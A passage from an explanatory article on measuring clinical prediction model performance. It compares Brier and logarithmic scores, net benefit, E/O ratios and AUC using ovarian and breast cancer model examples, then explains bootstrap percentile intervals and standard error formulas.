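| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 50% | 10 | 400 | 0.41 | 0.169 |

The Brier score here is the proportion of wrong results, so a missed case counts the same as a false alarm. Net benefit is the proportion of true positives minus a weighted proportion of false positives. At a threshold of 5%, the weight is 1/19, because a doctor with that threshold considers a missed case 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Per 1,000 patients, the more sensitive test finds 190 cases and gives 400 false alarms, so its net benefit is 190 − 400/19, or about 169 per 1,000. It is clearly better for these patients, but its Brier score is almost three times as high as the other test's.

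Treating the test results as certainties exaggerates the contrast. When Assel and colleagues instead used the proportion of patients with each result who had the disease as the predicted risk, the more specific test still had the lower score, 0.117 compared with 0.139.

They also compare two models with an AUC of 0.75 that are miscalibrated in opposite directions. One adds 1 to everybody's log-odds and the other subtracts 1. The model that overestimates risk has a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.154) but a higher net benefit at the 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). Its Brier score is worse because its predictions are further from the true risks. For a patient with a true risk of 20%, it predicts 40%, while the other model predicts 8%. But at a low treatment threshold, underestimating risk is more likely to lead to a harmful decision, because patients with slightly lower true risks than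 this one are predicted to be below the threshold and miss out on treatment.

Zhu and colleagues explain mathematically why the score and net benefit can disagree. If $R(c)$ is again the average cost per person at a treatment threshold of $c$, then

$$\mathrm{BS}=2\int_0^1R(c)\,dc$$

The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0% to 100%. These weights are the same for every model, unlike those implicit in the AUC, so Hand's objection to the AUC doesn't apply. But half of the weight goes to thresholds above 50%, which no surgeon in the lymph node example would use because they imply that a false alarm is worse than a missed case.

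One reply to the criticism is the weighted Brier score proposed by Zhu and colleagues, which puts more weight on thresholds doctors might use. They simulated two perfectly calibrated models with the same AUC (0.831) and scaled Brier score (0.372). With more weight on low thresholds, the second model had the better weighted score (0.073 against 0.096). It also had the higher net benefit at a threshold of 30%.

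Flores and colleagues average the loss over a limited range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%, with equal weight on each. To calculate this average, they move any predicted risk outside the range to the nearest end, calculate the Brier score, subtract the lowest score possible with risks confined to that range, and divide by the width of the range. When they repeated the comparisons by Assel and colleagues, this version ranked the tests and models in much the same order as net benefit at a 5% threshold.

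The choice of threshold range can reverse the ranking of models. Flores and colleagues tested four breast cancer models, one of which they had trained with a 2% treatment threshold in mind. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But it had the lowest average loss over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, which cover US recommendations for preventive tamoxifen.

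These replies improve the score by specifying which thresholds are reasonable, the information that Assel and colleagues said was missing. The criticism still applies to the ordinary score. However, Assel and colleagues do not reject the ordinary score as a measure of prediction accuracy, and have used it themselves in the early stages of developing models.

Net benefit at a single threshold also misses errors in predicted risk that don't move anyone across that threshold. Zhu and colleagues made one of their calibrated models overconfident by raising all risks of at least 30% and lowering the rest. Nobody crossed the 30% threshold, so net benefit there stayed at 0.384, but the scaled Brier score fell from 0.372 to 0.289. Such errors matter if doctors also use the predicted risks to tell patients what to expect.

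### The logarithmic score and confident errors

The logarithmic score, which machine-learning researchers call log loss or cross-entropy, is another strictly proper measure:

$$\mathrm{LS}=-\frac1n\sum_i\left[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

A lower score is again better. The predictions for the ten people score 0.395, compared with 0.500 for predicting a 20% risk for everyone. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score, including this one, splits into parts like those in Murphy's decomposition.

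The two scores differ most when a model is confident and wrong. If the event happens, one person adds the following to each sum:

| Predicted risk | Squared error | Logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.640 | 1.61 |
| 0.02 | 0.960 | 3.91 |
| 0.002 | 0.996 | 6.21 |
| 0 | 1 | Infinite |

The squared error cannot exceed 1, so it is almost the same for a predicted risk of 2% as for one of 0.2%. The logarithmic error has no upper limit. If person 6's predicted risk had been 0.002 instead of 0.20, the Brier score for the ten people would have risen from 0.127 to 0.163, about the same as for the constant prediction. The logarithmic score would have risen from 0.395 to 0.855, far worse than for the constant prediction.

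The Brier and logarithmic scores can rank predictions differently in expectation. Hoessly discusses an event with a true probability of 10%, for which one model predicts 0% and another 25%. The expected Brier score is lower for the first model (0.100 against 0.1125), because 0% is closer to 10% than 25% is. The expected logarithmic score is infinite for the first model and 0.398 for the second. If the event is a treatable cancer, most doctors would probably prefer the second prediction.

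Flores and colleagues show that the logarithmic score is also an average of $R(c)$ over all thresholds, but with a weight of $1/[c(1-c)]$. A threshold of 1% therefore gets about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 50%. This can be an advantage when the event is rare. If everyone's true risk is 1% and a model predicts 0.1%, the expected Brier score is less than 1% higher than for the correct prediction, while the expected logarithmic score is about 25% higher.

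The drawback of the logarithmic score is that one person can make it infinite. This happens if a model gives someone a risk of exactly zero and that person has the event, or a clerk records one by mistake. Analysts can avoid this by replacing zero with a small number, but the score then depends heavily on which number they choose. Using 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum for that person, and using 0.000001 adds 13.8. The Brier score needs no such adjustment, and one wrong outcome among 10,000 people can change it by at most 0.0001.

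## How should the three measures be read together?

Researchers have calculated all three measures for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on the same women. Landolfo, Ceusters and colleagues (*Comparison of the ADNEX and ROMA risk prediction models*, 2024) tested it on 894 women who had surgery at six hospitals (five of them cancer centres) in four countries. Of these, 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour.

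Van Calster and colleagues reanalysed the data and found an AUC of 0.911. The predicted risks added up to about 353 malignant tumours, which gives an E/O ratio of 0.81. The Brier score was 0.133, compared with 0.250 if every woman were given a risk of 49%.

ADNEX therefore ranked the women well but gave them risks that were too low. The spread of the risks was about right, so a simple correction should remove most of the error. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the same women with ADNEX's log-odds as the only predictor, and used it to recalculate everyone's risk:

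| Measure | Original ADNEX | Recalibrated ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| E/O | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.469 | 0.526 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.414 | 0.377 |

The results for the AUC and the E/O ratio were certain in advance, so the change in the Brier score is more informative. The score fell by 0.015, or 11%, which is roughly the amount miscalibration had added. Most of the remaining 0.118 comes from the randomness of outcomes and from information the model doesn't have, so further recalibration would hardly lower it. Testing the correction on the same women whose data were used to estimate it exaggerates the improvement, but probably only slightly, because the regression estimated just two parameters from 434 events.

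The underestimation doesn't seem to be limited to this sample. *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)* also found that ADNEX discriminated well (AUC 0.89) but predicted risks that were too low. This strengthens the case for correcting the model, although the size of the correction needed may differ between populations.

### Net benefit at a 10% threshold

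None of the three measures weighs the harm of a missed cancer against that of an unnecessary operation. Net benefit does, using the risk at which a doctor would change the treatment. For ADNEX, that risk is often set at 10%, the threshold for choosing advanced over conservative surgery.

The threshold implies how bad each error is. Suppose advanced surgery brings a benefit $B$ to a woman with a malignant tumour and a harm $H$ to a woman with a benign one. If a woman's risk is exactly at the threshold $t$, the doctor has no reason to prefer either operation, so the expected benefit, $tB$, must equal the expected harm, $(1-t)H$. The harm is therefore $t/(1-t)$ times the benefit, or one ninth at a threshold of 10%. Net benefit uses this fraction as the weight for false positives:

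$$\mathrm{NB}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of women with a malignant tumour whom the model flags, $FP$ is the number with a benign tumour whom it flags, and $n$ is the number of women. ADNEX flagged 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443. That number means little until we compare it with the alternatives:

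| Who has advanced surgery | Malignant tumours | Benign tumours | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| ADNEX risk of 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Recalibrated risk of 10% or more | 427 | 269 | 0.444 |

Compared with giving everyone advanced surgery, using ADNEX spares 296 women an unnecessary operation but misses 20 cancers. If each missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary operations, those 20 are as bad as 180. Using the model is therefore equivalent to avoiding 116 unnecessary operations, or 13 for every 100 women, without missing any more cancers.

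Recalibration barely changed the net benefit at this threshold, even though it corrected a large error in the average risk. It raised the predicted risk of another 118 women above 10%, and 13 of them (11%) had a malignant tumour. Operating on a group whose event rate is so close to the threshold does about as much harm as good. Classification accuracy fell from 79% to 69%, because it gives each of the 105 extra false alarms the same weight as each of the 13 extra cancers detected. The correction would still matter to a woman who wants to know her risk, and it could matter more to a doctor who uses a different threshold.

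A model can have a fairly high AUC and still not help with the decision. Landolfo and colleagues also tested ROMA, another ovarian cancer model, on these women. Its AUC was 0.85, but it had no clinical utility at thresholds below 27%. At a threshold of 10%, giving everyone advanced surgery would work at least as well as using ROMA. When half of the women have cancer and a missed cancer counts nine times as much as an unnecessary operation, a model has to spare at least nine women an unnecessary operation for every cancer it misses. ADNEX spared about 15. ROMA also underestimated risk more than ADNEX did, which makes missed cancers more likely.

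### Patterns and what to do about them

Van Calster and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true risks and could distort them in chosen ways. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people, with an event rate of 30%, and averaged the results:

| Predictions | AUC | E/O | Brier score | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.746 | 1.00 | 0.177 | 0.231 |
| 0.75 added to all log-odds | 0.746 | 1.47 | 0.200 | 0.229 |
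| 1 subtracted from all log-odds | 0.746 | 0.52 | 0.203 | 0.210 |
| Risks below 10% pushed towards 0, the rest towards 1 | 0.746 | 2.51 | 0.442 | 0.231 |
| 4 percentage points added or subtracted at random | 0.737 | 1.00 | 0.180 | 0.229 |

The models in the second and third rows have almost the same Brier score, but only the third is harmful. Treating everyone would have a net benefit of about 0.227, which is better than using predictions that are too low.

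In the fourth row, the Brier score is twice the 0.21 obtained by giving everybody a risk of 30%. Yet net benefit is as good as with the true risks, because every patient's predicted risk is on the same side of the 10% threshold as their true risk. A doctor who only wanted to know which side of 10% a patient was on could use these predictions as well as the true risks, but a patient with a true risk of 30% would hear that it was 93%.

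The random errors in the last row leave the E/O ratio at exactly 1. They lower the AUC and raise the Brier score only slightly, so an analyst without the true risks for comparison might miss either change in a single dataset of 1,000 people.

With real data, the three results together suggest what to investigate next. "High" and "low" are relative here, and a small study can produce any of the milder patterns by chance.

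| Results | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High AUC, E/O far from 1 | The order is right but the average risk is wrong, as with ADNEX | Check how the study counted events, then recalibrate if the difference in risk is real |
| Low AUC, E/O near 1, scaled Brier score just above 0 | The predictors hardly separate people, or people's risks hardly differ | Look for new predictors |
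| E/O near 1, scaled Brier score below 0 | Errors in opposite directions cancel | Draw a calibration plot and recalibrate the slope or the whole curve |
| AUC lower than at development, E/O near 1 | Patients are more alike, or the predictors have weaker effects | Compare the spread of predicted risks and check the calibration slope |
| Lower Brier score than in another study, but no higher AUC | The event is probably rarer | Don't compare the two scores |
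| Brier score near 0, or AUC well below 0.5 | A predictor reveals the outcome, or someone has reversed the coding | Distrust the data until someone has checked them |

The Gail model in the Nurses' Health Study fits the second row, with an E/O of 0.94 and an AUC of 0.58. Recalibrating it would correct almost nothing. New predictors might help, but only if they explain differences in risk that the model misses.

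### Six breast cancer models, five measures

Which of several models is best can also depend on the measure. *Combining Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Models* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compared three existing models and three combinations of them. BRCAPRO uses a detailed family history to estimate the chance that a woman carries a harmful BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation, and from that her risk of cancer. The Gail model uses a simpler family history along with biopsies and reproductive history. The two models use largely different information, so combining them might improve on both.

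The researchers combined the Gail model and BRCAPRO in two ways. First, they put the Gail model's relative risks into BRCAPRO for women without a mutation. Second, they fitted a regression with the two models' predictions as inputs, using data from 37,881 women from a hospital in Massachusetts. One version of the regression predicts only five-year risk, and the other predicts risk over any number of years. For comparison, they included the Tyrer-Cuzick model, which already uses both kinds of information.

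They tested all six on 7,314 American women, many with a family history of cancer, of whom 112 were known to have developed breast cancer within five years. The table shows their observed-to-expected ratios converted to E/O. The Brier and logarithmic columns give the percentage improvement over BRCAPRO. The last column gives net benefit at a 1.67% risk, divided by the event rate so that its maximum is 1.

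| Model | E/O | AUC | Brier | Logarithmic | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCAPRO | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Gail | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.22% | 0.88% | 0.18 |
| Tyrer-Cuzick | 1.02 | 0.67 | −0.05% | 0.89% | 0.28 |
| Gail inside BRCAPRO | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.21% | 1.61% | 0.24 |
| Regression, five-year | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.38% | 1.74% | 0.23 |
| Regression, any period | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.32% | 1.58% | 0.23 |

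Tyrer-Cuzick had the best E/O ratio and the highest net benefit, but the worst Brier score. The five-year regression had the best Brier and logarithmic scores, though it predicted 15% fewer cancers than occurred.

Tyrer-Cuzick's E/O ratio is good partly because its errors cancel. The model overestimated risk among women with a strong family history (E/O 1.35) and underestimated it among the others (0.88). Overestimating a risk that is already well above the 1.67% threshold doesn't change the decision, so it doesn't reduce net benefit, but it does make the Brier score worse. At this threshold, a missed cancer also counts as much as 59 false alarms, which favours a model that underestimates fewer women's risks. These two effects probably explain why the model came first on net benefit and last on the Brier score.

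The three combined models have the same AUC but different E/O ratios. The two regressions learned the level of risk from a general screening population and then underestimated it in women with more family history. Guan and colleagues had reweighted the training data to resemble the new population, but that evidently did not remove the underestimation.

Even a perfect model might not improve the Brier score by more than 0.38%, which is less than 0.0001 in absolute terms because the event is so rare. In a simulation where Gail inside BRCAPRO was the true model, its Brier score was only 0.25% better than BRCAPRO's and its logarithmic score 1.12% better. That simulation had over 700 cancers among 45,557 women, and Gail inside BRCAPRO had the better Brier score in 99.8% of resamples (samples of the same size drawn with replacement from the original one). In the real data, with 112 cancers, it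 had the better Brier score in only 76%.

The models' true rankings are uncertain, and the intervals for all five measures overlap. The five-year regression had a better Brier score than Tyrer-Cuzick in 91% of resamples, but Tyrer-Cuzick had the higher net benefit in 85%. The comparison also put Tyrer-Cuzick at a disadvantage, because the data lacked breast density, hormone therapy and genetic risk scores, all of which it can use. More than half of the women had no recorded age at first period, which both Tyrer-Cuzick and the Gail model require.

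### Which measures should a study report?

Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of predicted risks for people with and without the event in every validation. They consider neither the Brier score nor the E/O ratio essential.

The researchers argue against relying on the Brier score because it mixes two problems with different remedies. Poor discrimination is a reason to look for better predictors, while poor calibration is a reason to find out how the new setting differs from the old one. The developers of ADNEX can't tell which problem they face from a Brier score of 0.133, but they can from an AUC of 0.911 and a calibration curve that lies almost entirely above the diagonal. The researchers also say that the values of overall scores have no intuitive meaning. Others disagree, and the title of an article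 by Kattan and Gerds calls the scaled Brier score "an intuitive measure".

A plot of predicted risks shows how the risks are distributed, which no single number can. For ADNEX, most women with benign tumours had very low predicted risks, while the risks for women with malignant tumours ranged from moderate to high. A doctor can see from this that a low predicted risk is more informative than a moderate one.

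A single proper score, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, is most useful when someone has to choose between models. Separate measures can rank models differently, as when one model has a better AUC and another a better E/O ratio, while a strictly proper score gives a single ranking. It also responds to errors that a calibration plot can miss, such as risks that are too high for some people and too low for others with the same prediction. And it doesn't require an agreed treatment threshold, which helps when a model will inform several decisions or its use is undecided.

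*TRIAGE*, a 2026 reporting framework, also lists the Brier score among the measures to report, though it wrongly calls the score a calibration measure.

Van Calster and colleagues accept that overall scores are useful for comparing models on the same data, and their guidance is mainly about evaluating one model. Someone can also prefer proper scores for choosing between models without using them to decide whether a model belongs in a clinic. The two positions therefore conflict mainly when the decision is known and the measures disagree, as they did for the breast cancer models. If the only purpose is to offer preventive drugs at a risk of 1.67%, net benefit at that threshold should count for more than a Brier score that averages over thresholds nobody would use. If doctors will also tell women their risks, Tyrer-Cuzick's overestimation in those with a strong family history becomes a serious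 fault.

When studies omit the E/O ratio, later researchers also cannot pool it. *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* combined 11 studies of 8,271 tumours but could not assess calibration because most of the studies had not reported it. A ratio with its confidence interval takes one line to report and is much easier to pool than a set of calibration curves.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for the other measures but not for net benefit. In decision analysis, a doctor who must choose now should take the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the evidence for it is weak, so statistical significance should not affect the choice. They acknowledge that this is still debated. An interval is still useful for deciding whether to collect more data before adopting the model.

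## How is a bootstrap percentile interval built for a model tested on new people?

The bootstrap can produce intervals for the AUC, the E/O ratio and the Brier score in one run, and it needs only a list of predicted risks and outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues used it for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, with these results for the original predictions (their O/E ratio converted to E/O):

| Measure | Estimate | 95% percentile interval |
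|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.894 to 0.927 |
| E/O | 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.85 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 to 0.147 |

### The algorithm

Start with a validation sample of $n$ people, each with a predicted risk and a known outcome.

1. Draw $n$ people at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw. Some people will appear several times in this resample and others not at all.
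2. Keep each person's predicted risk and outcome together.
3. Calculate the AUC, the E/O ratio and the Brier score on the resample.
4. Repeat the first three steps $B$ times, for example 10,000.
5. For each measure, sort the $B$ values and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

In pseudocode:

```
for b = 1 to B:
    rows     = n numbers drawn from 1..n with replacement
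    pb, yb   = p[rows], y[rows]
    EO[b]    = sum(pb) / sum(yb)        # infinite if nobody has the event
    Brier[b] = mean((pb - yb)^2)
    AUC[b]   = auc(pb, yb)              # missing if only one outcome occurs

for each measure:
    interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its values
```

Here are three possible resamples of the ten people from the earlier example, in which persons 6 and 10 had the event:

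| People drawn | AUC | E/O | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 0.81 | 1.25 | 0.127 |
| 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 9, 10, 10 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 0.129 |
| 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10 | 1.00 | 2.64 | 0.079 |
| 1, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.269 |

The results vary a lot because two events give very little information about a model's performance. In the last resample, person 6 appears three times and person 10 is missing, so the only events left are ones the model ranked badly.

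The model stays fixed in every resample. Each person keeps the risk that the published equation gave them, so the analyst needs neither the equation nor the predictor values. *Comparison of bootstrapping approaches for identifying variance of predictive performance* gives a few lines of R code that calculate an interval for a Brier score this way. Refitting the model on every resample would answer a different question, which matters when the model was developed on the same data.

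Drawing risks and outcomes separately would break the link between them, and the resampled AUCs would centre on 0.5 however good the model was.

Calculating all three measures on the same resamples takes no extra computation and shows how they vary together. Any quantity that depends on the sample's event rate also needs recalculating in each resample. The scaled Brier score, for example, divides by $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, where $\bar y$ should be the event rate of the resample.

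The interval should be reported with the estimate from the original sample. The average of the resampled values is no better, because resamples centre on the sample's result rather than the population's. Some software makes it easy to report the wrong estimate. According to RDocumentation, the function for AUC intervals in pROC, a popular R package, returns a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. With the bootstrap option, the median can differ slightly from the sample's own AUC.

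### Why resampling a sample works

Repeating the ADNEX validation on thousands of new samples would show how far a single study's AUC is likely to be from the AUC in the whole population, but the researchers have only one sample.

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed using the sample in place of the population. Let $\theta$ be the population's value of a measure, $\hat\theta$ the sample's value and $\hat\theta^*$ the value in a resample. The error $\hat\theta-\theta$ cannot be observed, but a computer can generate any number of values of $\hat\theta^*-\hat\theta$. If the sample resembles the population, the two differences should have similar distributions. Efron's examples included the error rate of a classification rule and the estimation of a ratio, both closely related to the measures here.

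Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls this the plug-in principle and points out that statisticians already rely on it. The usual standard error of a mean, for example, uses the sample's standard deviation in place of the population's unknown one. The bootstrap uses the sample in place of the whole population. It doesn't create new data, so taking more resamples can't correct for an unusual sample.

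Efron's argument justifies using resamples to measure error, but using their percentiles as the ends of an interval needs further justification. Taken literally, the argument supports flipping the distribution of resampled values around the estimate. If resampled values tend to be above the sample's value, then the sample's value probably tends to be above the population's, so the interval should reach further down. The flipped interval runs from $2\hat\theta-q_{97.5}$ to $2\hat\theta-q_{2.5}$, where $q$ is a percentile of the resampled values. For ADNEX's O/E ratio of 1.228, the percentile interval is 1.171 to 1.288 and the flipped one is 1.168 to 1.285. The choice hardly matters here because the resampled values are almost symmetric around the estimate.

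For skewed distributions, the case for the percentile interval depends on a change of scale. Suppose some increasing function $m$, such as the logarithm, turns the measure into one whose estimates are normally distributed around the true value with a constant standard deviation $\tau$. The standard 95% interval on the new scale is

$$m(\hat\theta)\pm1.96\,\tau$$

On that scale, the resampled values are normally distributed around $m(\hat\theta)$ with the same standard deviation, so their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are exactly these two ends. An increasing function keeps values in order, so converting the ends back to the original scale gives the percentiles of the original resampled values. The analyst therefore gets the right interval without knowing $m$. In the lecture slides *Bootstrap confidence intervals*, Breheny considers this a compelling justification, because the percentile interval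 finds such a transformation automatically if one exists.

The percentile interval assumes that some transformation makes the estimate normally distributed, with no bias and a constant standard deviation. Such a transformation may not exist. In *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, DiCiccio and Efron (1996) describe a more general method, BCa, that allows for bias and for a standard deviation that changes with the true value. BCa gives the percentile interval when neither correction is needed.

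### Why E/O needs no log transformation

When researchers use a standard error to build an interval for a ratio, they usually work with the ratio's logarithm and convert the endpoints back. The percentile method doesn't need this step. Taking logs doesn't change the order of the resampled ratios, so the same resamples give the endpoints either way.

Inverting the ratio reverses the order. The resample with the 25th-lowest E/O has the 25th-highest O/E, so the ends swap places and each becomes its inverse. ADNEX's O/E interval of 1.171 to 1.288 is therefore an E/O interval of 1/1.288 to 1/1.171, or 0.776 to 0.854. A reader can convert any published percentile interval in this way without the data. (Software that interpolates between neighbouring values can introduce a tiny discrepancy.)

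Intervals of the form "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" depend on the scale used to calculate them, and the choice of scale can change the conclusion. In an example from Hesterberg, people with high blood pressure were 2.10 times as likely to develop cardiovascular disease as people with low blood pressure. The interval calculated on the ratio itself ran from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1 (no difference in risk). The interval calculated on the log scale and converted back ran from about 1.25 to 3.51, which excludes 1. The percentile interval was 1.31 to 3.70 on either scale.

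Percentile intervals also stay within a measure's possible range, because no resample can have an AUC above 1 or a negative Brier score.

### Resampling everyone or separately by outcome

The algorithm above draws from everyone at once, so the number of events varies between resamples. The alternative, stratified resampling, draws $n_1$ people from those who had the event and $n_0$ from those who didn't. This is the default for bootstrap intervals in pROC, whose manual recommends it especially when one group is small.

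Either method is reasonable for the AUC, which compares two groups, because group size carries no information about how well the model separates them. Hesterberg recommends fixing group sizes in such comparisons, even if the study could have ended up with different sizes.

For the E/O ratio, stratified resampling is wrong in an ordinary cohort study because it fixes $O$, which would vary if researchers repeated the study. Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a risk of 10% each, and 100 of them have the event. Every stratified resample has $E=100$ and $O=100$, so the ratio is always 1 and the interval has zero width. Resampling from all 1,000 people together gives an interval of roughly 0.83 to 1.20.

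The Brier score has the same problem. In this example, each person with the event adds 0.81 to the sum of squared errors and each person without it adds 0.01. Stratified resamples always give a score of 0.090, while resamples drawn from everyone together give an interval of about 0.075 to 0.105.

Stratifying understates the standard error of the log ratio less when a model separates people well, because $E$ then varies within each group, but the understatement is still considerable. For the recalibrated version of ADNEX, the reported spread of the risks implies that stratifying would reduce the standard error from about 0.024 to about 0.017.

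Hesterberg's general rule is to draw resamples in the same way as the original sample. A cohort study recruits people before anyone knows their outcome, so the analyst should draw from all participants together. The AUC should use these resamples too, since one set should serve all three measures.

### Resamples without events

Drawing from everyone can produce a resample in which nobody had the event. For the ten people, each draw has an 80% chance of picking someone without the event, so the probability is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. In larger samples with $O$ events, the probability is approximately $e^{-O}$, which is 0.7% with five events and less than 1 in 20,000 with ten. In practice, this happens only in studies that are already far too small.

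A resample that contains only cases or only non-cases still has a Brier score, but it has no AUC because there are no pairs of a case and a non-case to compare. pROC's *ci.auc* function leaves these resamples out and displays a warning. There is no better option for the AUC, but the report should include the number of resamples left out.

For the E/O ratio, leaving out resamples with no events would be misleading, because it would give the interval a finite upper end that looks more informative than it is. The ratio is infinite when the model predicts events and none occur, so these resamples belong at the top of the sorted list. In the ten-person example they make up 11% of the list, well over 2.5%, so the upper end of the interval is infinite. This is a fair result because two events are too few to rule out that the model greatly overestimates risk.

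### How many resamples to draw

Two analysts who bootstrap the same data will get slightly different intervals, because their computers draw different resamples. More resamples make this difference smaller. If the resampled values are roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, which estimates the measure's standard error, the simulation error of either end is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.025\times0.975/B}}{\varphi(1.96)}\,s\approx\frac{2.67}{\sqrt B}\,s$$

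where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve.

| Resamples | Simulation error of each end | For ADNEX's AUC ($s\approx0.0084$) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.189 $s$ | 0.0016 |
| 1,000 | 0.084 $s$ | 0.0007 |
| 2,000 | 0.060 $s$ | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 $s$ | 0.0002 |

The 1,000 resamples used for ADNEX were therefore enough for two decimal places, though the third could change if someone ran the analysis again.

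The simulation error is larger at the end of the interval with the longer tail, where the resampled values are more spread out. Hesterberg bootstrapped the average of 23 telephone repair times, which were strongly skewed to the right. The average had a standard error of about four hours, and with 10,000 resamples the simulation error was 0.07 hours at the lower end and 0.14 hours at the upper. He found these errors by bootstrapping the 10,000 resampled averages themselves, which works for any measure. E/O ratios are also skewed to the right when events are few, so their upper ends need more resamples than their lower ends.

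The recommended number of bootstrap resamples has risen as computers have become faster. In their 1993 textbook, Efron and Tibshirani considered 1,000 enough for intervals. DiCiccio and Efron used 2,000, which they described as ten times too many for a standard error but not too many for an interval. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use. He calculates that it takes about 15,000 to be 95% sure that the share of the bootstrap distribution beyond an endpoint, which should be 2.5%, is between 2.25% and 2.75%. With 1,000, the corresponding range is about 1.5% to 3.5%.

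Using fewer resamples doesn't necessarily make the interval miss the true value more often, because some intervals come out too short and others too long. Hesterberg compares this to tossing a coin to choose between a 96% interval and a 94% one. Coverage averages 95%, but the interval depends partly on chance. For a validation sample of a few thousand people, a computer can run 10,000 resamples in seconds or minutes, so there is little reason to accept this extra randomness. Recording the random seed lets someone else reproduce the interval exactly.

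### Closed forms for the AUC and the Brier score

Each measure also has a formula for its standard error, which gives the same answer every time and is a useful check on bootstrap code.

For the AUC, the usual choice is the DeLong method, which is the default in pROC. For each person with the event, calculate the share of people without it who have a lower risk, counting ties as half. For each person without the event, calculate the share of people with it who have a higher risk. Both sets of shares average to the AUC. If $S_1$ and $S_0$ are their sample variances, then

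$$\mathrm{SE}(\mathrm{AUC})=\sqrt{\frac{S_1}{n_1}+\frac{S_0}{n_0}}$$

In the ten-person example, the shares are 1 for person 10 and 5/8 for person 6, which makes $S_1$ 0.070. The shares are 1 for persons 1 to 5 and 1/2 for persons 7, 8 and 9, which makes $S_0$ 0.067. The standard error is therefore 0.21. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.40 to 1.22, whose upper end is impossible because an AUC cannot exceed 1. In a large sample with an AUC well below 1, the DeLong and percentile intervals should be close.

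The Brier score is a mean, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the squared errors divided by $\sqrt n$. For the ten people, this is 0.198/3.16, or 0.063, and the interval is about 0.00 to 0.25. The formula doesn't apply directly to the scaled Brier score, because its denominator also varies between samples. The same bootstrap code can compute intervals for both scores.

### Poisson, binomial and calibrated-model formulas for E/O

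The simplest interval for the E/O ratio treats $E$ as fixed and $O$ as a Poisson count, whose variance equals its mean. The standard error of $\ln(E/O)$ is then $1/\sqrt O$. But each person can have the event at most once, so treating $O$ as a binomial count is more accurate. The standard error is then $\sqrt{(1-\bar y)/O}$, where $\bar y$ is the event rate.

Both formulas treat everyone as having the same risk. A woman with a 95% risk of malignancy will almost certainly add one to $O$, and a woman with a 1% risk will almost certainly add nothing, so neither contributes much randomness. A sample that happens to include more high-risk women will have more events, but $E$ will also be higher, so the ratio will hardly change.

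To allow for this, let $\mu$ be the average predicted risk in the population and $\pi$ the event rate. In a large sample,

$$\ln\frac EO\approx\ln\frac\mu\pi+\frac1n\sum_i\left(\frac{p_i}{\mu}-\frac{y_i}{\pi}\right)$$

The sum divided by $n$ is a mean, so its variance is the variance of one term divided by $n$. If the model is calibrated, $\mu=\pi$ and each term is $(p_i-y_i)/\pi$. Among people with predicted risk $p$, the outcome averages $p$ and has variance $p(1-p)$. The variance of the log ratio is therefore

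$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\ln\frac EO\right)\approx\frac{\text{mean of }p_i(1-p_i)}{n\,\pi^2}$$

Results for the recalibrated ADNEX model can be used to compare standard error formulas with the bootstrap. For a calibrated model, the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the expected Brier score, here about 0.118. With 894 women and an event rate of 0.485, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.118/894}/0.485$, or 0.024. Van Calster and colleagues report a bootstrap percentile interval of 0.955 to 1.046 for the O/E ratio. Dividing its width on the log scale, 0.091, by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.023. The binomial formula gives 0.034 and the Poisson formula 0.048, about twice the bootstrap value.

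A standard error that is too large can hide miscalibration. If a model like this one had an E/O of 0.93, its log would be about three standard errors from zero with the calibrated-model formula but only 1.5 with the Poisson formula.

The three formulas are closely related. For a calibrated model, the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ equals $\pi(1-\pi)$ multiplied by one minus the scaled Brier score, so

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\underbrace{\frac1{\sqrt O}}_{\text{Poisson}}\times\sqrt{1-\pi}\times\sqrt{1-\mathrm{BS}_{\text{scaled}}}$$

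The first two factors together are the binomial formula. When everyone's risk is low, both square roots are close to 1 and all three formulas give nearly the same result. The table shows this for calibrated models in three invented populations, where half the people have 0.5 times the average risk and the other half have 1.5 times.

| Population | Events | Calibrated model | Binomial | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
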